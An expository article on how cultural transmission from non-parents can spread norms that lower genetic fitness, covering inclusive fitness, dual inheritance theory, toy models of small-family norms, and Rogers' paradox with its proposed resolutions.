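# Cultural evolution as a source of genetically maladaptive human behavior

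## What it means for culture to lower genetic fitness

Cultural evolution is the change over time in what members of a population learn from one another, and some of what they learn affects how many children they have. A girl who grows up with six siblings may get the idea from a schoolteacher that a proper family has two children, and act on it as an adult. Her parents did not teach her this, and if they had believed it, she would probably not have been born. The number of pupils who hear the idea from the teacher does not depend on how many children the teacher has.

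Anthropologists and biologists have argued about cases like hers since the 1970s. If people can learn habits from people other than their parents, a habit could spread even though those who adopt it leave fewer descendants than those who do not. Proposed examples include the small families of the modern world, celibate priesthoods, martyrdom and some suicides. Each is open to other explanations, and whether people leave fewer descendants must be judged carefully, because counting their children can give the wrong answer.

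### Counting descendants

Genetic fitness is an individual's expected genetic contribution to later generations. Using the expected contribution excludes the effects of luck. For example, a couple who lose their children in a flood may still have had habits that tend to increase fitness. Researchers cannot observe an expected value, so they usually count surviving children, or grandchildren where records allow.

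Relatives also carry copies of a person's genes, so a childless aunt can still affect how many of those copies reach the next generation. The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in 1964 to account for this, and Wild and West (2026) review his definition in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. Inclusive fitness is the number of offspring a person would have without help or harm from relatives and neighbors, plus the person's effects on other people's offspring, each multiplied by relatedness. Relatedness is one-half for a full brother or sister, one-quarter for a half-sibling, one-eighth for a cousin, and zero for a stranger. A behavior that reduces the actor's offspring by *c* and increases a relative's by *b* therefore raises inclusive fitness when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between them.

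Suppose a woman has two children when she could have raised five, and puts the time and money she saves into her sister's household. At a relatedness of one-half, she makes up for the three children she didn't have only if her sister raises six more children than she would have without the help. Nieces and nephews who would have been born anyway do not count. Help that the woman herself receives later in life does not count either. Wild and West explain that this help is credited to the helper, and crediting it to the recipient as well would count the same child twice.

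Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, points out that calculating inclusive fitness works only if each person's offspring can be divided into separate portions, each attributed to one actor. A grandmother's help may be worth more when an aunt helps too, and then the offspring can't be divided this way. Birch thinks the assumption is rarely exactly true but holds approximately when selection is weak in a particular way. The approximation is good enough to distinguish a large loss of descendants from a gain, but probably not good enough to settle close cases.

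A behavior is genetically maladaptive if it lowers inclusive fitness compared with an alternative open to the same person in the same setting. The same family size can therefore be maladaptive for one couple but not for another. Two children may be the most that a couple can keep alive in a famine, while a rich couple with two children in a healthy city could have raised five. Comparing people with their neighbors can miss this, because a wealthy family with four children, in a town where the average is three, may still have far fewer than it could have had.

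Another error comes from counting only one generation. If a farmer divides the land among six children, so that only two can afford to marry, and those two have three children each, the farmer has six grandchildren. A neighbor with three children, who all inherit enough to marry and have three of their own, has nine. Counting only children would wrongly rank the first farmer as fitter. Having few children therefore does not by itself show that a group's habits are maladaptive, and much of the empirical dispute over small families is about whether having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations.

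### Learning from parents, teachers and friends

Culture is information that people learn from others and that can affect their behavior, which is close to how Henrich and McElreath define it in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*. Someone who asks a neighbor which mushrooms are safe is learning socially, whereas someone who tastes an unfamiliar mushroom to see what happens is learning individually, from the environment. Other writers count the behavior itself as culture. The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman applied the word to learned traits, in a 1981 definition quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*. The difference matters when people don't act on their beliefs, as when a man holds a two-child ideal and passes it on to his students but has four children.

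Cultural variants are competing versions of a belief, norm or practice. For example, "two children are enough" and "take as many as God sends" are variants of a norm about family size. Variants need not pass intact from one person to another, as the "memes" of popular writing are supposed to. In *Cultural Evolution*, Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a young hunter who looks at the arrows of the three most successful hunters in his community and makes his own to their average length. He has inherited an arrow length without copying any one hunter's arrow. If everyone learns this way, arrow lengths will, under many conditions, move toward the best length for hunting.

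Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman sorted social learning by who teaches whom. In vertical transmission, children learn from their parents, which is how most learn their first language. In oblique transmission, they learn from other members of their parents' generation, such as a teacher explaining long division. In horizontal transmission, peers learn from each other, as they do with slang. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), the two geneticists published the first mathematical models of these processes in 1973, beginning with vertical and oblique transmission.

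The important distinction here is between learning from parents and learning from anyone else. A variant that people learn only from their parents, and that leads them to have fewer children, reduces the number of its own future learners. But a teacher, priest or friend can have a large following without having children. In the models in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, learning from people who do not reproduce weakens the effect of selection. How much non-parental learning a costly norm needs to spread has to be worked out mathematically. Published data can obscure the distinction because many studies label learning from both parents and unrelated experts "vertical", a convention that *Context congruence* acknowledges and follows. The share learned from parents is not always small. In 1986, Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza estimated that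 vertical transmission was extremely important for practical skills among the Aka, a foraging people of the Central African Republic.

People copy some variants, or some people, more readily than others, a tendency called transmission bias. Sometimes the variant itself is attractive, as when people who have used stone axes see a steel one and want it because it saves work. Henrich and McElreath call this a content bias. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others respect and defer to. It can help an apprentice cook learn a famous chef's recipes, but the apprentice may also adopt the chef's brand of knife and personal opinions, because it is hard to tell from outside which of a successful person's habits produced the success.

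Conformist bias is the tendency to adopt the most common variant more often than its frequency alone would predict. Henrich and McElreath give an example where it helps. Each villager, working alone, has a 60 percent chance of noticing that blowguns bring in slightly more game than bows. A newcomer who looks at ten villagers and does what most of them do has about a 75 percent chance of choosing the blowgun. The newcomer can follow this rule without knowing anything about hunting, so it would lead them just as surely to a bad habit that had already become common.

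With biases like these, some people and variants gain many more learners than others. Cultural fitness is the rate at which they gain learners. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, measures a person's cultural fitness by counting the people they influence in the next cultural generation. A teacher with thirty new pupils a year may score very high on this count while having no children.

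### Four explanations for a loss of descendants

Even if a careful study finds that people in a town leave fewer descendants than they could, copying others may have played no part.

People whose behavior lowers their genetic fitness may be suffering from mismatch, the harm that follows when an evolved disposition operates in conditions unlike those that shaped it. A desire for sex was once enough to produce children, but with contraception it no longer is. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson write that evolutionary social scientists who give culture little weight usually take this view, holding that a psychology that used to be adaptive now "misfires" because of the modern environment.

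A by-product is a side effect of a trait that is useful in other ways. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer explained beliefs about ghosts as by-products. Among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, a child who hears that ghosts have minds does not need to be told that ghosts can see and want things, because the child infers this using the same mental abilities used to think about people. Ghost beliefs may not lower genetic fitness, but other by-products can. In the imaginary town, a capacity for long-range planning that serves people well in most of life might lead some of them to choose not to have children.

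Chance can also spread a cultural trait that lowers genetic fitness. If the few large families in a small village happen to emigrate after one bad harvest, the small-family ideal becomes the local norm even though nothing favored it. Drift of this kind is part of genetic theory too. Birch notes that if a trait reduces its bearers' number of offspring, and gains to relatives do not make up the difference, any increase in the trait must involve some process other than fitness differences between organisms, such as drift.

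Finally, cultural transmission may favor the behavior itself. People who want two children might stay in education longer and become teachers and officials in greater numbers, which would give them more chances to pass on their views about families. The two-child ideal would then spread partly *because* of what it leads people to do, including having fewer children. Only this explanation makes culture a source of maladaptive behavior in the sense used here. To support it, evidence must show that people acquire the behavior from each other and that the pattern of who learns from whom favors it over an alternative that would leave more descendants.

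The explanations lead to different predictions, at least in principle. Drift should move some villages toward small families and others toward large ones, so it doesn't explain a fall in births across a whole continent well. If new conditions trigger the behavior directly, it should appear wherever those conditions do, regardless of whom people learned from. Differences between groups that arise without copying are called "evoked culture". If people copy the behavior, it should spread through schools, churches, shared languages and friendships.

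In real cases, cultural transmission will often combine with another cause, most likely a mismatch between evolved learning dispositions and modern environments. Henrich and McElreath allow that a content bias that once led people to adopt useful habits may now lead them to adopt harmful ones. Such a case still counts as cultural transmission, because the behavior would not have spread without copying. But Henrich and McElreath also argue that learning from successful people could spread harmful traits even in ancestral environments, so the cultural explanation does not depend on mismatch.

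### Should natural selection have prevented this?

In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson extended the new evolutionary theory of animal behavior to human beings, and critics attacked him for, among other things, ignoring the influence of culture, as Brown and Richerson (2014) recount. One defense held that culture made little difference to the theory. The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist William Irons both argued along these lines in 1979, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson later named the reasoning the "argument from natural origins". Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, sets it out in two steps:

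1. If the behaviors that people acquire culturally tended to reduce their fitness, natural selection would alter or destroy the capacity for culture.
2. Behavior should therefore tend to raise fitness, whether or not people acquire it culturally.

This is a strong argument because genes build the brains that do the learning, and a gene that led people to copy behavior that left them childless would not last. If the argument is right, researchers can predict family size without considering teachers and friends, by working out what number of children would leave the most descendants in the circumstances.

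Dual inheritance theory holds that human behavior evolves through two interacting systems of inheritance, genes and culture. Its main early statements are books by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in 1981 and by Boyd, an anthropologist, and Richerson, a human ecologist, in 1985. The central idea already appears in Boyd and Richerson's 1976 paper, *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model of the Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*. They begin with the objection that nobody supposes a person's many chromosomes conflict over how the person should behave, so adding culture should be no different from adding another chromosome. They answer that two chromosomes pass to offspring by the same rules, so the behavior that best transmits one also best transmits the other. Culture follows other rules. It can pass to strangers, mothers and fathers need not contribute equally, and people keep passing it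 on for years after their last child is born. The behavior that leaves the most cultural descendants can therefore differ from the behavior that leaves the most genetic ones.

Boyd and Richerson model the result as a game between genes and culture, with genetic and cultural fitness as the payoffs. The game reaches equilibrium when no genetic change would raise genetic fitness, given the culture, and no cultural change would raise cultural fitness, given the genes. This equilibrium generally maximizes neither kind of fitness. They offer celibate priesthoods as a possible example.

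A behavior often raises or lowers genetic and cultural fitness together. In *Evolution*, Richerson and Boyd (2000) give the example of drunk driving. A fatal crash removes the driver's genes from the population and also leaves one fewer person for others to imitate. People without children leave no direct descendants, but others can still imitate them, and they may have more time than parents do to influence others.

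This answers Alexander and Irons less completely than it might seem. In Boyd and Richerson's 1976 models, culture as a whole must still have a net benefit for genetic fitness, and learned behavior can stray from the genetic optimum only where culture gives people something that genes alone could not. But Boyd and Richerson denied that each separate habit must benefit fitness. The disagreement is therefore about what "tend" means in step 2. The claim that learned behavior is good for fitness on the whole is consistent with the early dual inheritance models, but it does not follow from step 1 that any particular norm, such as a two-child ideal, is probably good for fitness. The early mathematics did not settle the question either. Rogers observed that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's book had not let genes and culture evolve together, and that Boyd and Richerson's conclusions about natural origins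 rested on models in which the two evolved independently.

Nettle raises a different doubt. People reshape what they hear, often in a consistent direction, because of their evolved preferences and their own experience. A pupil who hears "two children" may remember "not too many" and have three. If such reshaping is strong, genetic selection still influences culture through people's evolved preferences, even when prestigious people have few children. Nettle also questions whether "inheritance" is the right word when two people discuss an idea until neither is clearly its source. That seems a fair description of friends talking about when to start a family, but less so of a classroom, where ideas pass mostly from teacher to pupil.

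## How a norm can spread while its followers have fewer children

Richerson and Boyd call the reply to Alexander and Irons the "dual inheritance argument". Applied to family size, it runs like this:

1. People hold different norms about family size, and they learn them partly from others.
2. Some of the people they learn from are not their parents.
3. Some positions in society give a person unusual influence over what others learn, and reaching or keeping such a position can leave less time and money for children.
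4. So a norm that leads people into these positions can gain followers even though its followers have fewer children than other people.

Boyd and Richerson begin from Darwin's conditions for selection, which requires only that a trait vary, that people inherit it, and that some versions leave more copies than others. Norms meet these conditions if learners resemble the people they learned from. Nettle's point that people reshape what they hear is a reason to doubt that learners do.

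McElreath and Henrich (2006), in *Modeling Cultural Evolution*, describe a model by Henrich and Boyd that partly answers this question. Suppose people tend to turn whatever they hear about family size into one of two ideas, "small" or "large". A pupil who hears "two" and a pupil who hears "three" both learn "small". Pupils greatly change what they hear, but because two stable ideas remain, even a slight tendency to copy some people more than others eventually determines which idea prevails. The result depends on there being more than one such idea, because if everyone tended toward the same number of children, whom they listened to would matter much less.

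The argument depends mostly on the premise about influential positions, and prestige is the usual explanation for the extra influence. Boyd and Richerson add that people receive cultural messages in sequence, so early ones can affect which later ones they accept. Parents who teach their daughter to respect schoolteachers make her more likely to listen when a teacher describes a proper family, even if the parents would have described it differently.

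### A toy model

Such a norm can spread, but whether it does depends on how much people learn from their parents, how many fewer children the norm's followers have, and how much extra influence those followers have. The numbers in the following model are invented for illustration.

Let *q* be the fraction of adults who follow a small-family norm. The norm cuts their fertility by a fraction *d*, so if other people average three children and *d* is 0.3, followers average 2.1. A share *v* of what children learn about family size comes from their parents, and the rest comes from other adults. Among those other adults, a follower is 1 + *m* times as likely as a non-follower to be the one a child learns from. The fraction of followers in the next generation is then

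*q*′ = *v* · *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *dq*) + (1 − *v*) · *q*(1 + *m*)/(1 + *mq*)

The part that begins with *v* describes learning from parents, which reduces the followers' share of the population because they have fewer children to teach. The other part describes learning from everyone else, which increases their share if *m* is positive. The denominators adjust for the population's average fertility and average influence.

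While the norm is rare, both denominators are close to 1, and each follower leaves about 1 + (1 − *v*)*m* − *vd* followers in the next generation. The norm therefore spreads when

(1 − *v*)*m* > *vd*

Followers have fewer children to pass the norm on to, but this doesn't reduce what people learn from non-parents, which is the only learning that the followers' extra influence affects.

If parents supply 60 percent of the learning (*v* = 0.6), followers have 30 percent fewer children (*d* = 0.3) and *m* = 0.6, the gain is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the loss is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so a rare norm grows by 6 percent per generation. With the same *d*, the norm spreads only if *m* exceeds about 0.13 when parents supply 30 percent of the learning, 0.45 when they supply 60 percent, and 2.7 when they supply 90 percent. If people learn only from their parents (*v* = 1), the norm declines however much others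 admire its followers. A norm of celibacy (*d* = 1) spreads at *v* = 0.6 only if *m* exceeds 1.5.

Learning from non-parents, such as teachers and friends, weakens the selection against small families, but something else has to favor small families before they can spread. If *m* = 0, the norm declines when parents have any influence and stays at the same frequency when they have none. Popular versions of the argument often omit this requirement and conclude that harmful norms spread simply because people learn from their peers.

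A norm that passes the threshold does not necessarily take over. It settles at

*q*\* = [(1 − *v*)*m* − *vd*]/(*dm*)

or takes over completely if that figure is 1 or more. In the example, *q*\* is 0.06/0.18, or one-third. The spread stops there because followers increasingly compete with one another for children's attention, and an advantage over non-followers is worth less when there are fewer of them. At this equilibrium the average is 2.7 children. If *m* is 2 instead of 0.6, the formula gives a little over 1, so everyone ends up following the norm and the average falls to 2.1.

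But the norm spreads slowly in this model. A rare norm that grows by 6 percent per generation takes about twelve generations, or three hundred years, to double. Even with *m* = 2, a norm that starts with 1 percent of adults reaches only about 37 percent after ten generations. Real birth rates have halved much faster. If cultural selection is behind these declines, it must be stronger than in these examples or act more than once in a generation.

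McElreath and Henrich give a reason to think that the tendency to imitate successful people can be strong. Hybrid corn reached Iowa in 1928, and nearly all the state's farmers were growing it by 1941. Its yield was about 20 percent higher than that of older varieties. In a simple model where successful strategies spread by imitation, a 20 percent advantage made the corn spread far too slowly, and it took an advantage of about 50 percent to match the actual thirteen years. Farmers seem to have responded to the difference as if it were larger than it was. However, the model leaves out what farmers worked out for themselves. It is also much harder to see whether a neighbor is better off for having two children than to see how good a neighbor's harvest is.

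### Counting the same person twice

In the toy model's first generations, a follower has 0.7 times the average number of children and 1.06 times the average number of cultural descendants. El Mouden, André, Morin and Nettle (2014), in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, set out a general way to keep these two counts apart. They use the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price devised to describe how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

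change in the average of *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a person's value of the trait, such as the number of children they think proper, and *w* is the person's fitness divided by the population average. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. It is negative if people with low *z* have more descendants. The other term is the average difference in *z* between descendants and the people they descend from, weighted by how many descendants each person has.

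Biologists normally use *w* to count offspring. El Mouden and colleagues use it to count cultural descendants, and show that selection on culture then favors whatever raises cultural fitness. The two counts need not agree. The covariance between ideal family size and *w* could be negative when *w* counts learners and positive when it counts children. Cultural selection would then lower the ideal family size while genetic selection favored people who want more children.

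They expect conflict whenever genetic and cultural fitness are not perfectly aligned. Genetic selection should then make people psychologically less susceptible to cultural traits that reduce their number of descendants, a process they call antagonistic coevolution. For instance, a disposition to ignore teachers' views on family size would become more common. McElreath and Henrich agree that culture cannot work against genetic fitness forever, although genes respond slowly, and people can't easily ignore bad norms without also missing good ones.

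Nettle's objection concerns the term E(*w*Δ*z*), which includes every consistent way in which learners depart from what they heard. El Mouden and colleagues think that such changes, which do not come from selection, are much more important in culture than in genetics. The toy model leaves them out. If 6 percent of the people who learn the small-family norm later drop it because they find they want more children, that cancels its 6 percent growth. A norm with only a modest advantage in influence is therefore fragile. Learners might also depart from what they heard in the other direction, in which case small families could spread with no help from influential people.

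### Why lower death rates could help

In many countries, birth rates fell only after death rates did. *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits* (Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues, 2020) uses a series of models to test whether lower mortality could itself help a low-fertility norm spread.

Their simplest model has fast and slow reproducers in an environment with limited room. Fast reproducers have birth rate *r*<sub>f</sub>, slow reproducers have a lower rate *r*<sub>s</sub>, and everyone has the same death rate, here written *μ*. Slow reproduction spreads much like an infection, because contact with slow reproducers converts fast ones at a rate *β*, net of conversions the other way. When a few slow reproducers enter a population of fast ones, their numbers grow through conversion at a rate *β*(1 − *μ*/*r*<sub>f</sub>) and shrink, because they have fewer children,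 at a rate *μ*(1 − *r*<sub>s</sub>/*r*<sub>f</sub>). The trait spreads if the first rate exceeds the second.

A fall in the death rate, *μ*, increases the norm's gain from persuasion and reduces its loss from lower fertility. In a full environment, births can only replace deaths, so when few people die, fast reproducers have few openings for their additional children. Longer lives also give each person more time to be persuaded. Fast reproducers win if the death rate is above an upper threshold, slow reproducers win if it is below a lower one, and the two coexist in between. With birth rates of 0.08 for fast reproducers and 0.064 for slow reproducers, a difference of one-fifth, and a *β* of 0.01, the thresholds are death rates of about 0.031 and 0.025.

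Wodarz and colleagues then placed individuals on a grid, where they could learn only from their neighbors. Each individual took account of every slow-reproducing neighbor but overlooked each fast-reproducing one 7 percent of the time. This bias could outweigh a one-fifth cut in the chance of reproducing, even though it is much smaller than the bias the toy model needs, because these individuals could reconsider repeatedly. Slow reproducers won at a low death rate, where an individual averaged about eight chances to reconsider in a lifetime. Fast reproducers won when the death rate was ten times higher and the average fell below one.

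The result about mortality assumes that slow reproducers have more social influence and that crowding limits population growth. Wodarz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not understand well how such influence works in reality. The result depends on crowding because, if a population can grow without limit, fast reproducers outgrow slow ones at the same pace whatever the death rate. This is a problem because populations grew a great deal while birth rates were falling. Wodarz and colleagues respond with a version in which each settlement has limited room but people keep founding new settlements, and the result still holds. They cite evidence that preindustrial European settlements had local limits of this kind.

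They also used this version to simulate a whole transition. After they cut the death rate to one-sixth of its starting value, the average birth rate halved within two or three generations, or roughly 50 to 100 years. But they chose the settings to produce a change of about that speed. Slow reproducers had a fifth of the birth rate of fast ones, and *β* was 25 times the fast birth rate, so people converted one another very quickly. Cultural transmission can therefore work fast enough if people are that easily persuaded, but we need evidence from real populations to tell whether they are.

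Another version lets family size vary continuously. Individuals adopt a weighted average of their neighbors' family sizes, with more weight on slower reproducers, and sometimes make small copying errors. At high death rates, reproduction climbs to its maximum. At intermediate death rates, it hovers around a stable level, but only if people learn from those near them. At low death rates, it keeps falling until the population dies out. Nothing in the model can stop this decline, because the model contains no genes and nobody in it wants children for their own sake. The extinction is better read as a sign of what cultural selection would do unopposed than as a forecast.

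Wodarz and colleagues describe another model, by Ihara and Feldman, in which a norm of valuing education spreads first and creates the conditions for a fertility-reducing norm to follow. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, counted only a modest number of published models and noted that their predictions are often similar to those of evolutionary approaches that start from different assumptions. A good fit to a falling birth rate is therefore weak evidence for any one of them. She also proposes studying the origin, spread and persistence of low fertility separately, since each may have different causes. The models above mostly concern the spread. They start with a few people who already want small families and do not explain how that preference arose.

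### How much do people learn from their parents?

For a norm to spread this way, people must learn a good deal from people other than their parents. In *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, McElreath and Strimling (2008) reviewed the evidence that parents are the main source of culture and found it ambiguous.

A 1982 study by Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues found that college students resembled their parents in various ways. But the students might have picked up the same habits from other adults who resembled their parents, or inherited the tendencies genetically. The psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued that for traits such as personality, shared genes account for nearly all the resemblance between parents and children. Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza's work among the Aka relies on people's own reports of who taught them, and these can't be checked against behavior because nearly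 everyone in the community does things the same way. The anthropologist Robert Aunger has argued that people credit their parents partly because they feel they ought to.

McElreath and Strimling consider Aunger's own study of food taboos in the Ituri Forest, in central Africa, one of the best on the question. His analysis suggested that children first acquire taboos from their parents, but that later learning among adults greatly affects which foods each person avoids. If norms about family size work the same way, a survey of ten-year-olds would greatly overestimate *v*, because people decide how many children to have after years of listening to others.

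*The life history of learning* presents a model in which a trait changes both its bearers' fertility and the share of their children's learning that comes from parents, and so alters the conditions for its own spread. A norm of keeping children in school longer might work this way, because children would spend more of their time with teachers and classmates.

One might have expected natural selection to keep *v* high for behavior that affects fertility. McElreath and Strimling modeled a population in which genes determine whether people learn for themselves, copy a parent or copy another adult. When a behavior affects fertility, a child's existence is evidence that its parents behaved in the way that raises it. In their example, a couple has four children if both partners behave that way, three if only one does, and two if neither does. With one couple of each kind, a child who copies a parent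 at random has a 61 percent chance of acquiring the better behavior, whereas a child who copies someone else's parent has a 44 percent chance. If the behavior instead affects whether children survive to adulthood, and all families start out the same size, copying a parent no longer has this advantage.

On that reasoning, people should be especially inclined to copy their parents about having children. McElreath and Strimling suggest that learning from non-parents may also encourage what they call "parasitic" beliefs, which spread easily but harm the people who hold them. Learning from parents would partly protect against such beliefs, much as a parasite that passes only from parent to child may spread better if it does not harm its host. Their model did not include parasitic beliefs, so this is a conjecture.

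But the advantage of copying parents depends on a fairly stable environment. Just after conditions change, most parents' habits are out of date, and a child's own parents are unlikely to be among the few people who have found something better. Children who look beyond the family find the new behavior sooner. McElreath and Strimling therefore predict that the young will pay less attention to their parents in times of rapid change. A girl whose village has just acquired a factory, a clinic and a school may have good reason to think that her teacher understands the new world better than her mother does. She may be right about most of it and still adopt a norm that leaves her with fewer descendants.

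## Rogers' paradox: whether social learning raises a population's fitness

Copying a teacher may leave a girl with fewer descendants, but copying might be so useful in general that people who do it still have more descendants than people who work everything out for themselves. The argument from natural origins depends on this idea, which Rogers tested in 1988 by imagining a species called the snerdwump. Natural selection leads many snerdwumps to copy, yet their average fitness is no higher than if none of them did. The result is now called Rogers' paradox because it seems to conflict with the success of our species, which most researchers credit to culture.

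### The thought experiment

The snerdwumps' environment is always in one of two states, say wet or dry, and they have two behaviors, one suited to each state. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability *u* and leaves the environment equally likely to be wet or dry, so the environment switches with probability *u*/2. A snerdwump has fitness *w* + *b* if its behavior suits the environment and *w* − *b* if it doesn't, so *w* is the average fitness of a snerdwump that guesses.

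Some snerdwumps learn individually. They always find the right behavior, but the time, energy and danger involved cost them a fraction *c* of the benefit *b*. Their fitness is

*w*<sub>I</sub> = *w* + *b*(1 − *c*)

and it does not depend on what other snerdwumps do.

The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, which costs them a smaller fraction, *s*, of the benefit. Whatever they copy, an individual learner must once have discovered it. If *p* is the share of copiers in the population, the chance that the discovery is exactly *τ* generations old is *p*<sup>*τ*−1</sup>(1 − *p*), because *τ* − 1 copiers in a row must have passed it on. The chance that nothing has disturbed the environment since then is (1 − *u*)<sup>*τ*</sup>. If something has, the copied behavior is no better than a guess. Adding up the expected benefit over every possible age of the discovery gives the copier's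 fitness:

*w*<sub>S</sub> = *w* + *b*(1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)/[1 − *p*(1 − *u*)]

When copiers are rare, nearly all of them copy an individual learner, so their information is only one generation old and they get it cheaply. When almost everyone copies, hardly anyone is checking the environment, and a copier's fitness falls to that of a guesser. Selection increases the share of copiers until the two kinds of learner do equally well, which happens at

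*p̂* = 1 − (1 − *c*)*u*/[(1 − *u*)(*c* − *s*)]

This mixture exists only if (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*) is greater than 1 − *c*. Otherwise copying never spreads.

Rogers drew his graph with *w* = *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9, *s* = 0 and *u* = 0.8. Individual learners have a fitness of 1.1. A lone copier among them has a fitness of 1.2, but a copier in a population of copiers has 1.0. Copiers spread until they make up about 56 percent of the population, when their fitness has fallen to 1.1. Average fitness is therefore 1.1, the same as if nobody copied.

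The result doesn't depend on those extreme numbers. Average fitness at the equilibrium is always *w* + *b*(1 − *c*), which contains neither *s* nor *u*, so reducing the fitness penalty for copying or making the environment more stable does not raise it. If *u* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the share of copiers rises to about 93 percent, but average fitness is still 1.1. When conditions for copying improve, more snerdwumps copy, and their information gets older until the advantage is gone.

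### What Rogers concluded

The model is a counterexample to the claim that culture must raise average fitness if natural selection produced the capacity for it. Selection often fails to raise average fitness when a strategy does worse as it becomes more common, and copying is such a strategy.

At equilibrium, average fitness is the same with copying as without it, so the model does not show that culture *lowers* fitness. A snerdwump that copies would also gain nothing by switching to individual learning. Yet in Rogers's example, only 55 percent of copiers behave in a way that suits the environment. The behavior of the other 45 percent is genetically maladaptive, since the alternative would have served them better, even though selection favors the way they learned.

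Rogers measured how well behavior follows the environment by the correlation between the two:

*r* = (1 − *c*)/[(1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)]

In the example, *r* is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. A researcher who ignored culture would predict that snerdwumps do what is best in each environment, and would explain *r*², or a quarter, of the variation in their behavior. The formula compares the efficiency of individual learning with that of copying. Because *r* is always above zero, selection always constrains culture somewhat. The constraint is strong when individual learning is nearly as efficient as copying, and can be negligible when it is much less so.

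Rogers therefore rejected both the argument that culture makes genetic models irrelevant to human behavior and the argument that those models must work because the capacity for culture evolved by natural selection. He expected how well they work to depend on the behavior. The Aché, foragers in Paraguay, choose their prey much as a model without culture predicts, perhaps because the food supply changes too quickly for tradition to be a good guide. Hunting techniques go out of date slowly and are hard to discover alone, so he expected such models to explain them poorly. Family size seems more like a hunting technique, since nobody can try several family sizes and compare the numbers of grandchildren. However, Rogers warned that his model is probably a poor guide to social behavior, where the payoff depends on what other people do.

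He also thought that human culture really is beneficial, and listed four features missing from his model that might explain why:

1. Snerdwumps with high fitness are no more likely than others to serve as models for copiers.
2. Copiers have no bias toward behaviors that raise fitness.
3. Nobody improves on what they copy, so knowledge decays instead of accumulating.
4. Snerdwumps do not choose how to learn according to the quality of the information available.

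Later models have restored these features in various combinations. To resolve the paradox, a model generally has to let another strategy replace pure individual learners, not just make copying more attractive. As long as some pure individual learners remain in a well-mixed population at equilibrium, and nothing changes their fitness, everyone else's average fitness must equal theirs.

### Choosing when to copy

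Most resolutions of the paradox let learners choose between copying and learning for themselves. *Evolution of learning strategies in temporally and spatially variable environments* (Aoki and Feldman, 2014) reformulates one that Boyd and Richerson published in 1995. In this model, each individual first gets a noisy reading of the environment, then acts on it if it is clear or copies someone if it is ambiguous.

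Suppose the readings point the right way 84 percent of the time. Someone who acts only on fairly clear readings, and copies otherwise, might copy in just under half of cases but would be right about 96 percent of the time in the rest. Copying thus makes individual learning more accurate, because people no longer have to rely on it when the evidence is poor. Average fitness at equilibrium is higher than without copying, though still not as high as it could be.

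Kameda and Nakanishi (2003), in *Does social/cultural learning increase human adaptability?*, let simulated individuals switch selectively between individual and social learning. Populations with social learning had higher average fitness than populations without it over a broad range of conditions.

Learners can also copy someone first, judge whether the copied behavior works, and turn to individual learning only if it doesn't. Magnus Enquist and colleagues named this strategy "critical social learning" in 2007. Boyd and Richerson (1996) had already analyzed a similar strategy in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*. They found that it can outperform individual learning however common each strategy is in the population, as long as the mental equipment for copying doesn't reduce fitness too much.

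An example with invented numbers shows how large the gain can be. Suppose that individual learning succeeds 60 percent of the time and reduces fitness by 0.2, a correct behavior adds 1 to fitness, copying is accurate and doesn't reduce fitness, and the environment has a 10 percent chance of changing each generation. Individual learners have an average fitness of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If everyone is a critical social learner, about 94 percent of the population has the correct behavior at equilibrium. In the next generation, about 84 percent copy a behavior that still works, and the remaining 16 percent learn for themselves. Their average fitness is about 0.91. Pure individual learners can't survive alongside critical social learners, so their presence doesn't hold the population's average down to 0.4.

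Enquist's group also studied "conditional social learners", who try individual learning first and copy only if it fails. In their model, critical learners usually outcompeted conditional ones. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2010) confirmed that either strategy can raise average fitness, but found that conditional learners often win where the environment differs from place to place. A neighbor's behavior is less likely to suit one's own surroundings there, so critical learners often have to spend effort on both kinds of learning.

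The same distinction between copying and checking appears in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025), which simulates a population with free access to an AI system that has learned from all its members. This access did not improve average understanding at equilibrium, but it did when people could reject the system's answer and learn for themselves.

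### Improving on what one copies

Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, modeled solutions that people can refine step by step, as when someone sharpens a rock to make a better axe and someone else adds a handle. The paradox remains in this model, because pure copiers still bring no average benefit. They add no steps of their own and lose some through copying errors, so if everyone only copied, the useful knowledge would eventually be lost.

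The paradox disappeared for "individual refiners", Ehn and Laland's term for learners who copy first and then always try to improve on the result. Each refiner gets the benefits of both social and individual learning, and the next generation can start from the improvement. Refiners accumulated far more knowledge over the generations than learners using any other strategy in the study.

Critical social learners succeeded less reliably. Their strategy is unstable if every refinement is worth as much as the last. If refinements bring diminishing returns, the strategy raises average fitness only when learners have a high enough standard for a good solution. In one example, the best standard for an individual was three steps of refinement, but six would have been best for the group. An individual stops when another step would lower its own fitness, even though others could have copied that step.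 Selection on individuals therefore leaves some of the possible benefit of culture unrealized even after the paradox is resolved.

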